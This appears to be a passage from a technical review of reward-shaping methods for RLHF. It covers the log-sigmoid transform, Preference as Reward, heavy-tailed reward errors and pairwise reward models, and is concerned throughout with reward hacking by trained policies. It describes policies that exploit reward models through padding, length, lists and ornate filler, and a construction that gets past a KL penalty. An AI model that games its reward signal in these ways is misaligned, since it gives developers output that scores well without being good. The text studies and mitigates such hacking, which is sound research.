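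A decisive experiment would use PPO to train policies on four rewards from the same reward model: the raw reward, the centred reward, and each of these multiplied by the same λ. No run would divide the reward by its running standard deviation. Each reward would need several values of β and several random seeds, and an independent judge would compare the policies at equal measured KL divergence from the SFT model. If centring matters, the two centred rewards should give better responses at the same KL divergence. If the gains came from λ, the four curves of quality against KL divergence should coincide, with the λ runs ending further along them.

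Two additions would help to identify the cause. The first is to add a random number of known size to all scores on each prompt, which should harm ordinary PPO if the critic's errors matter but leave centred PPO and RLOO unaffected. The second is to have the judge compare the policies throughout training, because the critic gradually learns each prompt's level, so a benefit that depends on its errors should be largest early on.

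## Capping the gain above a reference

Subtracting a reference response's score leaves the gaps between the other responses to that prompt unchanged. To shrink a suspiciously large gap, a developer has to pass the difference through a nonlinear function. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, the paper that found no effect from centring alone, Wang and colleagues proposed the log-sigmoid:

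transformed reward = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference score for the prompt. Far below the reference, the transformed reward is almost the same as the centred reward. It is −0.69 at the reference and levels off towards 0 above it.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid

The derivation starts from a goal for the policy. Suppose that every response is either good or not, and that the policy should write what the reference policy would write if somebody kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, the policy's probability for a response should then be proportional to

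(probability under the reference policy) · P(good | x, y).

Wang and colleagues raise the last factor to the power 1/β to control how strongly training favours good responses. Under the KL-penalised objective with a reward u, the best policy is proportional to the reference policy's probability times e^(u/β). The two expressions match if

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

Wang and colleagues call a response "good" if a person would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), and the transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability.

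With β = 1, training favors responses that would win one comparison with the reference, while β = 0.1 favors those that would win ten independent comparisons in a row. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's probabilities are correct. If the reward model wrongly gives a padded response a 98% chance of winning, the formula treats it as 98% likely to be good. Any protection against reward hacking therefore comes from the flattening of the curve, not from the definition of the goal.

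### Why every prompt needs its own reference

Comparisons determine raw rewards only up to an offset for each prompt, and a nonlinear function of the raw reward would depend on that offset. In the worked example, the reference response scores 2, the good response A scores 3 and the padded response B scores 6. If a developer used log σ(r) without a reference, an offset of +10 would raise the scores to 12, 13 and 16. All three transformed rewards would then lie within 0.00001 of zero, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the prompt. With an offset of −10, B would lead A by 2.98 points, almost the full 3, so the cap would have almost no effect. Subtracting the reference score first removes the offset, so the transformed rewards are the same whatever the offset is.

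Wang and colleagues tested the version without a reference on helpfulness, and it did worse than the raw reward.

The spread of scores can also differ between prompts. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied by prompt. Their method replaces a response's score with the share of 100 reference-policy responses that it outscores. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this share as long as their order is preserved, and the share stops rising once a response outscores all 100. With PPO, the method gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summaries. The logarithm of the share is closely related to the log-sigmoid reward, and training on it amounts to teaching a policy to imitate best-of-n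 sampling.

### The effect on a false lead

Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their rewards are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference's. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

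The next table applies the transform to the worked example, with β = 1 and equal probabilities under the reference policy.

| | Reference response | A (good) | B (padded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Transformed reward | −0.693 | −0.313 | −0.018 |
| Best policy's probability, centred reward | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |
| Best policy's probability, transformed reward | 22.6% | 33.0% | 44.4% |

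B's lead over A shrinks from 3 points to 0.295, but B is still the most likely response. The log-sigmoid is monotone, so a higher raw reward always gives a higher transformed reward, and A can't move ahead of B.

A smaller KL penalty can undo the shrinkage. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the transformed reward multiplies the odds of B against A by about 19, almost as much as the raw reward does at β = 1. In practice, Wang and colleagues used a lower range of β with the transform (about 0.02 to 0.14) than without it (about 0.09 to 0.29) to cover a similar range of KL divergence on helpfulness.

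The transform has a more lasting effect on this prompt's pull relative to other prompts. Suppose that on a second prompt, a poor response scores 4 points below the reference and a better one scores 1 point below it. The raw reward gives the better response a 3-point lead, the same as B's lead over A. The transform reduces the lead on the second prompt only to 2.70 points, nine times B's transformed lead. If the developer lowers β to 0.9, training favours the better response on the second prompt 20-fold, as the raw reward would at β = 1, but favours B over A only 1.4-fold. The policy therefore uses more of its permitted KL divergence to improve poor responses and less to raise scores that are already high.

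### Choosing the reference

The reference score sets the point at which the reward starts to level off. Wang and colleagues recommend using the score of a response that is good but within the policy's reach, in a range where the reward model is still informative. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that", which are harmless enough but not helpful. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the SFT model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores, which is about one standard deviation above the mean under the normal distribution they fitted.

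If the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the responses are still mediocre. If it is too high, most responses fall on the nearly straight part of the curve, so the cap has little effect. Raising the reference score in the worked example from 2 to 6 would increase B's transformed lead over A from 0.295 to 2.36 points. Using a high percentile can set the reference too high when the SFT model already writes some responses that exploit the reward model. If a fifth of its responses were padded like B, the 85th percentile would be B's own score.

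### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, using Anthropic's datasets of about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. They used half of each dataset to train the reward model and the other half for reinforcement learning. The reward models (T5) and the policy (PaLM 2) were the same small networks as in the centring test. They trained at eight KL strengths for helpfulness and six for harmlessness so that they could compare the two rewards at similar distances from the SFT model.

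The evaluation used two judges. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference dataset. Under this judge, a response won only if it scored above the 85th percentile of SFT responses for helpfulness or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a larger PaLM 2 model, prompted to choose between the policy's response and a random SFT response in both orders. The transformed reward did better than the raw reward on both tasks, under both judges and at every KL distance. The T5 judge could share biases with the reward models because they were trained on the same data, so the matching result from the PaLM 2 judge is important, although that judge is from the same model family as the policy.

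At a similar KL divergence, the transformed reward also produced fewer very low and very high raw reward scores. The fall in low scores suggests that the transformed reward improved responses to prompts that training on the raw reward had neglected. The fall in high scores is weaker evidence that reward hacking decreased, because the capped reward adds little for very high scores, whether or not they are deserved.

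More direct evidence comes from two habits that the reward models favoured. Policies trained for helpfulness on the raw reward often wrote lists, which Eisenstein and colleagues had also observed, and those trained for harmlessness often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both habits were much less common with the transformed reward. However, the team found the second habit by looking for recurring topics in responses from a policy trained on the raw reward, so they would have missed any shortcut used only by policies trained on the transformed reward.

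The benefit may not hold in every setting. When Fu and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on another model and dataset, the win rate still fell during training, though it ended far higher than with the raw reward.

### Combining several rewards

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless. The usual method takes a weighted sum of the two raw rewards, so a very high score for one property can make up for a poor score for the other. Adding log-sigmoid rewards works differently because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

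log P(good on A) + log P(good on B) = log [P(good on A) · P(good on B)].

If the judgements of the two properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and the second does so with probability 0.45 on one property and 0.99 on the other. Each response's raw rewards add up to 4.39, so training on their sum does not change the relative odds of the two responses. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 for the first response and 0.446 for the second, so training on the transformed sum with β = 1 raises the odds of the first relative to the second by a factor of 1.8.

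The independence assumption is a simplification. An annotator who finds an answer helpful may also judge its risks more leniently. Reward models can also share errors. If both give a bonus for a polite tone, that bonus counts twice.

In the experiments, a response won if it beat the median SFT response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Summing the transformed rewards produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling for n up to 191. The advantage appeared even close to the SFT model, where there was little reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the logical AND. It increased as the policies moved further from the SFT model and those trained on raw rewards began to exploit the reward models. The reference scores replace the weights as the way to balance the two goals. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that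 reward level off sooner, so training concentrates more on harmlessness.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A cap matters most if the reward model occasionally gives a response an enormous score by mistake. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty cannot be relied on when the raw reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however low, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

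The proof constructs this policy by moving a little probability to extreme scores. Suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises this chance to 10/t but otherwise behaves the same. With t = 1,000, the change affects 1% of responses and raises the mean reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it affects one response in 100,000 and still raises the mean by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the reward is light-tailed, for example if the reference policy's chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), the same construction raises the mean by about 10 points, but the KL divergence stays near 10 however large t is.

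If the extreme scores come from errors, the average true quality of the policy's responses hardly improves, because almost all of them are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that PPO would find them.

A bounded reward rules out this construction. With the log-sigmoid, moving 1% of responses from the reference level to extreme scores gains at most 0.01 · log 2, or 0.007 points, instead of 15. The cap must apply to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that if only the average reward were capped, a policy could still reach the cap with a few extreme scores and almost no KL divergence.

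The cap gives less protection when β is smaller. The optimal policy can raise the odds of a response, relative to one at the reference level, by a factor of at most 2^(1/β). That is about 1,000 for β = 0.1 but 10^15 for β = 0.02, which is near the lowest value that Wang and colleagues used. If the SFT model wrote a hacked response once in a billion attempts, the response would remain rare at β = 0.1 but could dominate the policy's output at β = 0.02.

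Capping also has a drawback when extreme rewards are genuine. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. The log-sigmoid would still penalize large losses almost in full, but it would reward a huge profit only slightly more than a good one.

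It is less clear how often language reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, while the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

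Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of capping in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking but gives the rewards heavy tails. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a KL penalty and measured quality with a stronger reward model. Quality rose and then collapsed, much more clearly than with the original reward. The shape of the reward can therefore affect over-optimisation even when the ranking stays the same.

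Changing the penalty is an alternative to capping the reward. Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes the policy more heavily for making a few responses vastly more likely. Quality then levelled off instead of collapsing. However, they used the same coefficient for both penalties, and their Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may simply come from a stronger penalty.

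### Wrong rankings among the best responses

Over-optimisation can occur without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality decline, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably because quality and error are not independent.

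An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how errors that depend on quality can limit it. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are also normally distributed, with twice the standard deviation of quality. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre responses with large errors. With selection for ever higher scores, average quality would level off one standard deviation above where it started, because the better of these responses need smaller errors to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues conclude instead that it returns to where it started. A log-sigmoid with a fixed reference would leave the same responses at the top.

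The outcome can be worse if large errors tend to occur with low quality. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a heavy-tailed case in which selecting for higher reward drives quality to its minimum. They also study normally distributed quality and error, with variances a and b and covariance c. In that case, each extra point of reward changes quality by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points. This ratio is positive under their assumption that quality varies more than the error, but it can be negative if the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of reward lowers quality by a quarter of a point, even though both distributions are light-tailed.

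Errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most harm because training gives those responses the most weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, model this with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for a response with a reward of 1 by a factor about 150 times larger than for one with a reward of 0.5. If the reward model reverses the order of the best responses, the win rate is acceptable near the reference policy but collapses further from it. If the reward model ranks the top 10% correctly, the win rate comes close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence, even if it scores the rest inaccurately. A cap weakens the incentive to favour wrongly ranked responses at the top, but it also weakens the incentive to prefer excellent responses to good ones.

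Zhang and colleagues therefore try to improve the ranking itself. A language model writes grading criteria for each prompt and refines them by looking for what distinguishes two excellent responses. On pairs of strong responses, refinement raised the criteria's agreement with a GPT-4.1 judge from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors. For a policy trained on medical questions, the win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. Over-optimisation still appeared in longer runs, but much later than with the original criteria.

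## Using the probability of beating a reference as the reward

The log-sigmoid reward levels off above the reference, but it has no lower limit. A response that scores 20 points below the reference still receives about −20. Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm and use the probability itself as the reward, a method they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

PAR reward = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response, so it lies between 0 and 1. The references come from the SFT model. With several references, PAR averages the probabilities, which gives the expected share of references that the response would beat. Averaging probabilities instead of scores limits the effect of one odd reference. With five references, no single one can change the reward by more than 0.2, however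 wrong the reward model's score for it is.

In the worked example, the reference response gets a PAR reward of 0.5, the good response A gets 0.731 and the padded response B gets 0.982. B's lead over A shrinks from 3 points of raw reward to 0.251, but B stays ahead because the sigmoid always rises with the raw reward.

### Two design principles

Fu and colleagues first posted the method in February 2025 and revised the paper in late 2026. They base PAR on two principles:

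- The reward should be bounded.
- It should grow quickly at first and then converge gradually.

The reward is bounded because, in PPO runs with a given reward model, the win rate tends to fall once the raw reward passes a certain level. Another argument for the bound is that very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict and lead to overly aggressive updates. The other principle concerns the pace of learning. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, so its centred reward starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Learning should therefore be fast early on and slow down as the policy pulls ahead of the references.

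An earlier version of the paper listed centring as a third principle, to remove prompt-level offsets.

Many curves satisfy these principles. The team also considered sigmoids two and three times as steep, the hyperbolic tangent, and a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to the sigmoid. They recommend the plain sigmoid because of its results and because it can be naturally interpreted as a preference probability.

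### The difference from the log-sigmoid

The slope of each curve is how much the transformed reward rises per extra point of raw reward. If z is the centred reward, the log-sigmoid's slope is 1 − σ(z). PAR's slope is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), which is the log-sigmoid's slope multiplied by the probability of beating the reference.

| Centred reward | PAR reward | Slope of PAR | Slope of the log-sigmoid |
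|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Well above the reference, the log-sigmoid and PAR curves are almost equally flat. Far below it, the log-sigmoid rises by nearly one point for each point of improvement in the reward, while PAR gives almost no signal. At a centred reward of −5, PAR's slope is about 150 times smaller than the log-sigmoid's.

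The log-sigmoid's main effect was to shift training towards prompts with poor responses, which PAR does not do. On the second prompt in the earlier example, where both responses were poor, the log-sigmoid made the better response's lead nine times as large as B's lead over A. Under PAR, both leads are 0.251, because the sigmoid is symmetrical around zero.

This matters little when the references are ordinary SFT responses, since most of the policy's responses then start near the steep part of the curve. Using expert answers as references could cause problems. If the policy started 5 points behind the reference on a hard prompt, improving by 1 point would raise its reward by only 0.011, compared with 0.231 if it had started level with the reference. Training would then do little to improve the policy on the prompts where it has most to learn.

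### Problems with the theory

A theorem in support of bounding the reward limits the variance of the return, the discounted sum of the rewards at each token. If every token's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)². Fu and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, which gives a variance limit of 1,000,000.

The policy receives the PAR reward only once, at the end of the response. This gives a much tighter limit than the theorem's, because a single number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The theorem's limit is so loose because it allows for a full reward at every token. In most training of language models it would be infinite, because γ is commonly set to 1, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which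 PPO applies at every token and which does not have to lie between 0 and 1.

For unbounded rewards, the theorem gives a minimum variance proportional to s²/(1 − γ²), where s² measures the spread of each token's reward. With s² = 1, that expression is about 500. The maximum variance for bounded rewards is 1,000,000, so a minimum of this order for unbounded rewards does not show that bounded rewards vary less.

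A flatter sigmoid, σ(z/2), is a counterexample to a theorem added in one version of the paper, which states that σ(z) minimises the variance of the policy gradient among smooth, increasing curves that run from 0 to 1 and pass through 0.5 at zero. The proof reduces to minimising the average squared reward when z follows a standard normal distribution. That average is 0.293 for σ(z) and 0.264 for σ(z/2), and even flatter curves bring it closer to 0.25. Low variance also cannot be the whole aim, because a nearly constant reward has very little variance and the policy learns almost nothing from it.

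### A cap with a weak KL penalty

The KL coefficient β in these experiments was 0.005, a tenth of the value in the Shen paper and about a quarter of the lowest value that Wang and colleagues used with the log-sigmoid. The best policy multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(difference in reward/β), so such a small β undoes much of the cap's effect on that policy.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Their PAR rewards differ by 0.009, and 0.009/0.005 = 1.8, so the best policy still raises the odds of the second response over the first about sixfold. The raw reward would raise those odds by a factor of about 10^200, so the cap helps a great deal here. But for B and A the exponent is 0.251/0.005, or about 50, and the factor is more than 10^21. An optimal policy would therefore produce B almost every time, as it would with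 the raw reward.

Any protection against responses like B must therefore come from training that ends before it reaches the optimum. PAR does slow training. At the reference, its slope is 0.25, which has the same local effect as keeping the raw reward and quadrupling β to 0.02. At 4 points above the reference, the equivalent β is 0.28. The KL penalty thus becomes stronger relative to the reward as the policy's scores rise, so a run of fixed length changes the policy less.

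PAR may also help the critic. The team found that the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the raw reward. Part of the reduction comes from the scale of the rewards, because the loss is a squared error. Dividing all rewards by 10 makes it 100 times smaller even if the critic's predictions are no better relative to the spread of the rewards. The greater steadiness is more informative, but a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the share of the reward's variance that the critic predicts, would be better evidence.

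### Results with PPO

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, and a version of the UltraFeedback dataset with one preferred and one rejected response per prompt. Fu and colleagues trained the SFT model on the preferred responses for two passes through the data, then trained the reward model and the PPO policy for one pass each. PAR used ten reference responses per prompt by default. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, served as the judge.

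The team tuned the training settings so that the raw reward kept growing, which makes reward hacking easier to observe. The policy trained on the raw reward broke down. When asked for an outline of a presentation on chip design in aerospace, it produced a string of ornate phrases with no clear meaning. In a run on HH-RLHF, a user asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compare, and the policy praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length without comparing prices.

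The table gives length-corrected win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2. One column is for the policy at the end of the PPO run, and the other is for the saved version with the highest win rate on the team's own test prompts.

| Method | Change to the reward | Final policy | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping | Limits it to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
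| Standardising | Subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Regularised reward model | Penalises large scores during reward-model training | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| ODIN | Leaves out a separately learned length score | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Takes log σ of the lead over the 85th percentile of SFT scores | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
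| Min-max scaling | Maps the running minimum to 0 and the running maximum to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | Takes the probability of beating the references | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR also had the highest final score on MT-Bench, 5.06 out of 10, compared with 4.88 for min-max scaling, 4.56 for the SFT model and 1.93 for the raw reward. PAR's responses were about a third longer than the SFT model's, while the raw-reward policy's were more than twice as long.

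The abstract of one version gives PAR a lead of at least five percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. In the table, its lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction. Some of this lead may be noise, since PAR's final policy beat its "best version" by 1.4 points, even though the team had picked that version for its high win rate on other prompts.

The comparison with the log-sigmoid is also less direct than it looks, because the log-sigmoid used a higher reference point and so stayed steep up to higher scores. If the SFT scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a response 3 points above their mean is only about 1 point above the log-sigmoid's reference. The log-sigmoid's slope there is 0.27, while PAR's slope, measured from the mean, is 0.05. The β of 0.005 was also well below the range Wang and colleagues had tested for their transform. A test of the curves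 themselves would use the same reference for both and try several values of β.

### Bounding without a reference

PAR combines a bound with a reference. Outside their main comparison, Fu and colleagues tested subtraction alone, averaging the centred reward over the references without rescaling or capping it. This performed significantly worse than a bounded reward, and they conclude that centring alone is not enough.

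Applying the sigmoid to the raw reward, without subtracting a reference reward, performed significantly worse than PAR with a single reference. As with the log-sigmoid, reward offsets probably put many prompts on a flat part of the curve.

Min-max scaling bounds the reward without using a reference, and its results were close to PAR's. It leaves prompt-level offsets in place, so they can't have done much harm in this experiment. It probably succeeded because it weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. If raw rewards range over 20 points, min-max scaling divides them by 20, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1.

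The team's experiments with a stronger penalty support this explanation. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw reward slowed the growth of the reward and improved the win rate. Limiting the raw reward to a fixed maximum, such as 5 points, had a similar effect, and lower maximums worked better. The clipping method may have failed because its maximum, set one standard deviation above the running mean, rises along with the policy's rewards.

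A stronger KL penalty did not explain all of PAR's advantage. The run with β = 0.1 reached about the same raw reward as PAR but had a consistently lower win rate. This is some of the best evidence that the shape of the curve helps, because it compares policies with similar scores. But it covers only one stronger penalty. Testing a range of coefficients would show whether PAR gives better responses at every distance from the SFT model.

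### More time to stop training

At their best, all nine methods scored between 69.0% and 72.2% (last column of the results table), and PAR was in the lower half. Training on the raw reward produced a policy about as good as PAR's before the policy became useless. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance. They explain that shaping the reward leaves the best possible policy unchanged and only makes shortcuts harder to find. Without a KL penalty, any reward that keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt has the same best policy. By the same argument, a response that wins by exploiting the reward model remains the best one under PAR.

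PAR therefore gives developers a longer period in which they can stop training and have a good policy. Under the raw reward, a developer has to measure quality with an independent judge throughout training to find the best version. With PAR, the last version was good enough without this work, which matters most when independent judgements are expensive.

The team tested how long this period lasts by training the three most successful methods for a second pass through the data. PAR kept its high win rate, but min-max scaling and WARM did not. A linear rescaling rewards raising a high score as much as raising a low one, so the policy may still reach the harmful region, only later.

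PAR's protection also eventually failed in one case, with Llama 3 8B and HH-RLHF. Its win rate stayed above 60% from about 10,000 to 30,000 training steps and then declined, although PAR was still among the top three methods. The team suspects the cause was how quickly the sigmoid approaches its upper limit. It also lists the choice of that limit, the initial slope and the rate of convergence as open questions.

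### When the predicted preference stops matching the judge

PAR treats the sigmoid of a score difference as a probability. Fu and colleagues tested this by comparing the average predicted probability of beating the SFT responses with the policy's win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. For the methods that transform the reward, the two agreed fairly well at first, but the win rate dropped suddenly once the predicted probability passed about 0.8. PAR avoided most of this drop because its predicted probability rarely rose that high. For the methods that change the reward model itself, such as ODIN and WARM, the two never matched.

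A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only about 1.4 points over the reference, since log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. PAR's slope there is still 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum. A response can gain another 0.2 by moving from 0.8 to 1, which is two-fifths of the reward available above the reference. PAR therefore keeps rewarding higher scores well past the level where they stopped predicting quality. A curve that flattened at 0.8 might fit this reward model better, but the threshold probably differs between reward models, and finding it requires independent judgements.

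The threshold is also an average over the test prompts, so it can't be used to identify which responses the reward model has misjudged. In the worked example, A has a predicted preference of 0.731 and B has 0.982, so a cap at 0.8 would cut B's lead to 0.069. But on another prompt, a score of 0.982 may be accurate, and the same cap would remove most of the incentive to write that response.

### Other algorithms and base models

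The revised paper extends the tests to four base models and three more training methods: GRPO, DPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that has a critic but does not clip its updates. The results are less favourable to PAR outside the original setting. With GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B, PAR slowed the policy's decline and ended with a win rate of 0.62, against 0.52 for the raw reward. DPO reached 0.74. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the raw reward ended slightly higher than PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81.

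GRPO leaves PAR less to do because it already rescales the rewards of each group of responses. This cancels any linear change, including min-max scaling, but PAR is nonlinear and does have an effect. Suppose a group consists of the three responses in the worked example:

| | Reference response | A (good) | B (padded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO weight, raw reward | −0.98 | −0.39 | 1.37 |
| GRPO weight, PAR | −1.21 | −0.03 | 1.24 |

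Under PAR, GRPO no longer pushes the policy away from A, but it still reinforces B strongly. The cap barely changes the overall size of the update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the capped rewards.

This becomes a drawback when all the responses score highly. Suppose four responses lead the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 7 points. Their PAR rewards lie between 0.982 and 0.999, a range of only 0.017. After GRPO's division, their weights range from −1.64 to 0.91. The cap was meant to make such differences negligible, and the division makes them large again. (It does still reduce the weight of the top response, which is 1.34 with the raw reward.)

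Experiments with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward support the concern about this division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that dividing can magnify noise when the responses to a prompt hardly differ in true quality. Removing the division improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made the responses more varied. A developer who wants PAR's cap to limit the size of updates might therefore do better to subtract the group mean without dividing. Fu and colleagues note that GRPO did not show reward hacking in their original experiment. The win rate fell late in training, but the raw reward fell too, so the policy was getting worse by both the judge's and the reward model's standards.

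PAR cannot change DPO. Standard DPO has no separate reward model for PAR to transform. Online DPO can use a reward model to label new pairs, but the labels depend only on which response scores higher, and PAR's sigmoid does not reverse that order.

These limits matter because critic-free methods have overtaken PPO and now dominate practice, as Yang and colleagues found. Any benefit PAR brings by making the critic's task easier does not carry over to these methods.

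### Evidence from other teams

*Echo-N1* (2025) tested the same form of reward in training a 32-billion-parameter model for empathetic conversation. The team fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on its own preference data. The reward model picked the preferred response in 98% of test comparisons, but it rewarded length so strongly that policies soon wrote responses of the maximum permitted length. It had apparently learned to favor length because the preferred responses in its training data were typically longer.

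The team then compared using WorldPM's raw score as the reward with using the probability that the policy's response would beat a fixed reference, chosen from the preferred responses in the preference data. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples with the raw score and about 4,000 with the probability. The reward also grew more smoothly with the probability. This is independent support for the idea that using the probability delays reward hacking, but the delay was short and the policy still ended up exploiting length.

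The *Echo-N1* team attributes the delay to the reference, which the policy has to beat to earn a high reward. However, the run without a reference also used an unbounded score. Separating the effects of the reference and the bound would require a third run with a bounded score and no reference. Min-max scaling's strong result in the PAR experiments suggests that the bound could account for much of the delay.

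Replacing the probability with a reward of 1 for a predicted win and 0 for a predicted loss delayed reward hacking further. In the worked example, A and B both beat the reference, so both would receive 1. This removes B's false lead, which PAR only shrinks. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective would then keep the odds of B against A the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

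That protection has drawbacks. The policy gains nothing by improving a response that already wins, and it gets no signal if it never beats a demanding reference. The threshold can also be wrong. A padded response that is worse than the reference still earns the full reward if its length bonus raises its score above the reference's, which may be why hacking was delayed and not prevented.

Bounding a reward without using references can also help when developers add several rewards together. *FLOORA* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for architectural design with GRPO, using both a reward model and automatic checks that scored its designs between 0 and 1. The reward model's score was unbounded. Without normalisation, it grew far larger than the other scores, and the designs did much worse on geometric correctness and on meeting functional requirements. Normalising the reward model's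 score with a moderate scale fixed this in tests with three random seeds. GRPO's division couldn't have fixed it, because it rescales the total reward and leaves the balance between its parts unchanged. PAR would also put the reward model's score on a scale from 0 to 1, but here a developer could get the main benefit without generating reference responses.

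## Reward models that read two responses together

The log-sigmoid and PAR compare two responses only after the reward model has scored each one separately. A joint reward model reads the prompt and both responses in a single input and then judges the pair:

- separate scores: P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))
- joint reading: P(y₁ beats y₂) = f(x, y₁, y₂)

A reward model that scores each response separately gives the padded response B in the worked example 6.0 whatever it is compared with. A joint model can take into account that B only repeats what the reference response already says. It can also measure qualities that exist only between two outputs. *PaCo-RL* (2025) trains image generators with a pairwise reward model because scoring images one at a time can't measure how consistent they are with each other.

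Reading both responses together doesn't guarantee better judgements, however. If the preferred response in the training data is usually longer, a joint model can easily learn to pick the longer one, because it has both as input.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A joint model can also represent preferences that no single score can. Suppose three responses differ on three criteria:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
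|---|---|---|---|
| Response D | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Response E | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Response F | Worst | Best | Middle |

A person who picks whichever response is better on two of the three criteria prefers D to E, E to F, and F to D. If 70% of people choose this way in each pair, then under the Bradley-Terry model D would have to score 0.85 points higher than E, E higher than F by the same amount, and F higher than D by the same amount. These three differences must sum to zero, but they sum to 2.54. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, whereas a joint model can predict 70% for each.

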